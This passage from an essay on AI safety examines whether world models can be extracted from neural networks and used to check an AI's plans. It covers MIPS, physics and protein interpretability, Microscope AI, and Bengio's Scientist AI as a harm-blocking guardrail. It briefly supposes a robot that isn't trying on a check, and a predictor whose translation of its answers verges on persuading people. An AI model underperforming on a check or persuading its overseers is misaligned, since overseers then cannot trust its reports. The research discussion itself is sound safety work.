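In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted complete algorithms, though from much simpler systems. Their method, MIPS, starts with a small recurrent network trained on a task like those in programming exercises. It converts the network into a *finite state machine*, a list of internal states with rules for moving between them. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the rules and writes it as Python code.

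Suppose a recurrent network learns to add two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right. Its activations might be dozens of decimal numbers, but if it has learned the task well, they will fall into two clusters, one for when there is a 1 to carry and one for when there isn't. An *integer autoencoder*, which compresses activations into whole numbers, could label the clusters $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. The formula search would then find that, for digits $a$ and $b$, the network outputs $(a + b + c) \bmod 2$ and carries a 1 whenever $a + b + c$ is at least 2. There are only eight combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a person can check them all and be sure the code works for numbers of any length, which no amount of testing on the original network would establish.

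MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that such networks can learn. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs for them. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't, leaving 19 that neither solved. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models. It still matters that MIPS learned nothing from human code, because it could therefore in principle recover an algorithm that no person had written.

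MIPS works because the networks' activations fall into a small number of clusters and a short formula describes how they change. Neither condition is likely to hold for a network that has learned about a hospital. Even where MIPS succeeds, it recovers the procedure that solves one task, which includes a world model only if the task requires one.

### Findings about the natural world

Physicists have extracted formulas from networks trained on real or simulated data. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects affect one another, while forcing the networks to pass as little information as possible between the objects. They then searched for formulas that matched this information. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula that predicts how concentrated dark matter is in a detailed simulation. The new formula was more accurate than the network on data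 unlike the training data. An extracted model can therefore generalize better than its source, at least when researchers design the network to keep the part they want small and separate.

Biologists have less control over the networks they study. In 2024, Simon and Zou applied sparse autoencoders to a network trained on protein sequences. They found features that matched known parts of proteins, and used those features to identify protein database entries that seemed to be missing a label. Early in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a more ambitious result from a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from blood. They concluded that the lengths of the fragments were an important and previously overlooked clue.

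This is the companies' own account, and a network can rely on a pattern that comes from how one laboratory handles its samples. Other laboratories can check the pattern by measuring fragment lengths in new patients, without access to the network. If it holds up, it doesn't matter whether the interpretability method was sound. But such a test checks only one finding at a time. A checker that has to approve a robot's next plan needs the whole relevant part of the model to be right, including parts that nobody has thought to test.

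### What extraction might leave behind

Ruthenis divides a world model into a store of concepts and a simulation engine that uses them to work out what would happen. He is fairly confident that people could learn to read the store but less confident about the engine, which may draw on the system's rules of thumb. His example is a person who imagines walking through a dark forest and feels that something dangerous is hiding there. The feeling may encode a good prediction that appears nowhere in the person's explicit knowledge. Similarly, a robot's habit of slowing down near the loading door could be its only record that the shelves there are weak. A list of facts about shelves extracted from the robot would then omit the danger.

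Researchers can look for such omissions by running the extracted model in place of the original and comparing their performance. MIPS passes this test when its code solves the task. The chess concepts were not meant to pass it, since they are only a few directions among many.

There is also evidence that current language models don't store their knowledge in one place. Ruthenis discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers edited a model to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model behaved as if the tower were in Rome when asked about the tower, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. He expects a unified world model to form anyway, because an AI that plans across many areas has to combine its knowledge of all of them. But he suggests that this may happen only around the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason and plan about anything people can.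 He also thinks that an AGI with an accurate picture of itself would probably be too dangerous to interpret. If both are true, there may be only a short period in which the world model is worth extracting and extraction is still safe.

### Planners inside the model

A model of a warehouse with people in it has to predict what those people will do. To predict where a forklift driver will go, it must work out which route would suit the driver's purposes, which is planning. Someone could then ask the model what a brilliant driver who wanted to block the fire exit would do, and get a good plan for blocking it. Ruthenis accepts that modelling people certainly requires general search, and that advanced modelling of any kind might. So developers can't make a predictor safe simply by removing every optimization process from it.

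One reply is that simulated people can't act in the real world. On this view, a system is dangerous if it models how its own output will affect the world and chooses the output accordingly, which a pure predictor doesn't do. This seems right as long as people use the model only as a source of information. The argument is weaker if they build a planner on the model, because a useful way to plan may be to consult simulated experts and do what they would do, including for the same reasons. Leaving people out of the model would avoid the problem and still allow work on proteins or materials. But the model could not then predict whether a plan would injure, deceive or anger anyone, which a safety check needs to do.

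### Using the model fast enough

Even a complete and faithful model may be too hard to use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a chess network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. If a concept appears in half the positions, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Olah would expect this of a network that has gone beyond human play, although probes can also fail because the deeper layers encode the same concepts in a more complicated way.

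One reader of Ruthenis's post suggested avoiding the problem by building an AI whose world model consists of English, equations and code. Ruthenis doubted that the model would stay readable. He expected the wording to drift from ordinary usage. He also expected the text to grow to terabytes of interconnected statements, so that each plan would produce more material than people could sort through. Finally, he thought that consulting a language model at every step would take far too much computation.

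Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, which is the most practical objection to them. A person can study a finding about cold nights and change a delivery schedule, but can't steer a robot's arm many times a second. The approach therefore suits a small number of important decisions, such as which drug to test or how to design a safer system. Hubinger adds that a group of developers with a large lead and very good tools might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time. A new planner or an automatic verifier would be much faster, since no person has to take part in each decision. But people could then no longer test each claim before acting on it, which was the best reason to trust the microscope.

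### Whether the theorem supplies the model

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a solution to the shortage of models for safety work, because people could extract one from any sufficiently capable agent. However, the theorem fits these strategies badly. It applies to agents that pursue many long-term goals, so people would first have to build the kind of system that Microscope AI is meant to avoid. It gives no guarantee for an agent that cares only about the next step, although keeping an agent short-sighted is one way of making it safer. Richens and colleagues cite systems for protein structure and new materials as examples of AI that already predicts what people can't model, but the theorem doesn't cover these systems because they are predictors, not agents with goals. The observer also has to supply the list of states, so the theorem can't replace Microscope AI as a source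 of new concepts.

Verification needs accurate probabilities for rare accidents, where the error bound is weakest. Suppose a loaded shelf has a 1 per cent chance of falling, but engineers extract a figure of zero and use it to check a plan that loads 100 such shelves. The verifier will correctly prove that, according to the model, no shelf falls. The true chance that at least one falls is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

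The method seems more useful as a check on a model obtained another way. If researchers read a 0.30 chance of a fall from the robot's activations, they can ask it a few either-or questions and see whether its choices switch where that figure implies they should. A disagreement would show that they had misread the activations, that the robot was using something else, or that it wasn't trying. This check needs questions only about the transitions that matter to one plan.

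### Training a predictor from the start

People could avoid extraction altogether by training a system solely as a world model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals and take no actions. It could help scientists choose experiments, or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

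The design uses several theories at once, which an extracted model usually doesn't. Suppose that, based on the records, there is an 80 per cent chance that only cracks make shelves fall, in which case a certain load has a 2 per cent chance of bringing one down. There is a 20 per cent chance that cold also matters, in which case the figure is 40 per cent. A guardrail with a 5 per cent limit would allow the load if it used only the more likely theory. Averaging over both gives $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.40$, or 9.6 per cent, so it would block the load. A network trained in the ordinary way may have learned only one theory, in which case a model extracted from it would not include the other.

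The system answers questions directly, so nobody has to locate a model in its activations, but people still have to know that the answers mean what they seem to mean. If the system learns mainly from human writing, it might assign a high probability to "the shelf is safe" because people would write it. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat a written claim as evidence that somebody made the claim, and to infer separately whether it is true. This addresses the human simulator directly. However, the truth of the claim is then a hidden variable in the system's theories, and someone has to establish that the variable labelled "safe" represents whether the shelf is safe rather than what a careful inspector would conclude.

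Ruthenis identifies a related problem for any system trained to predict. Training rewards the system for particular answers rather than for having a good world model, so the system has to find those answers in its model and translate them into a form people can use. He worries that, in a very capable system, this translation would itself need general intelligence and might be close to persuading people of the answers. Reading the model from the inside would avoid relying on that translation but would again require extraction.
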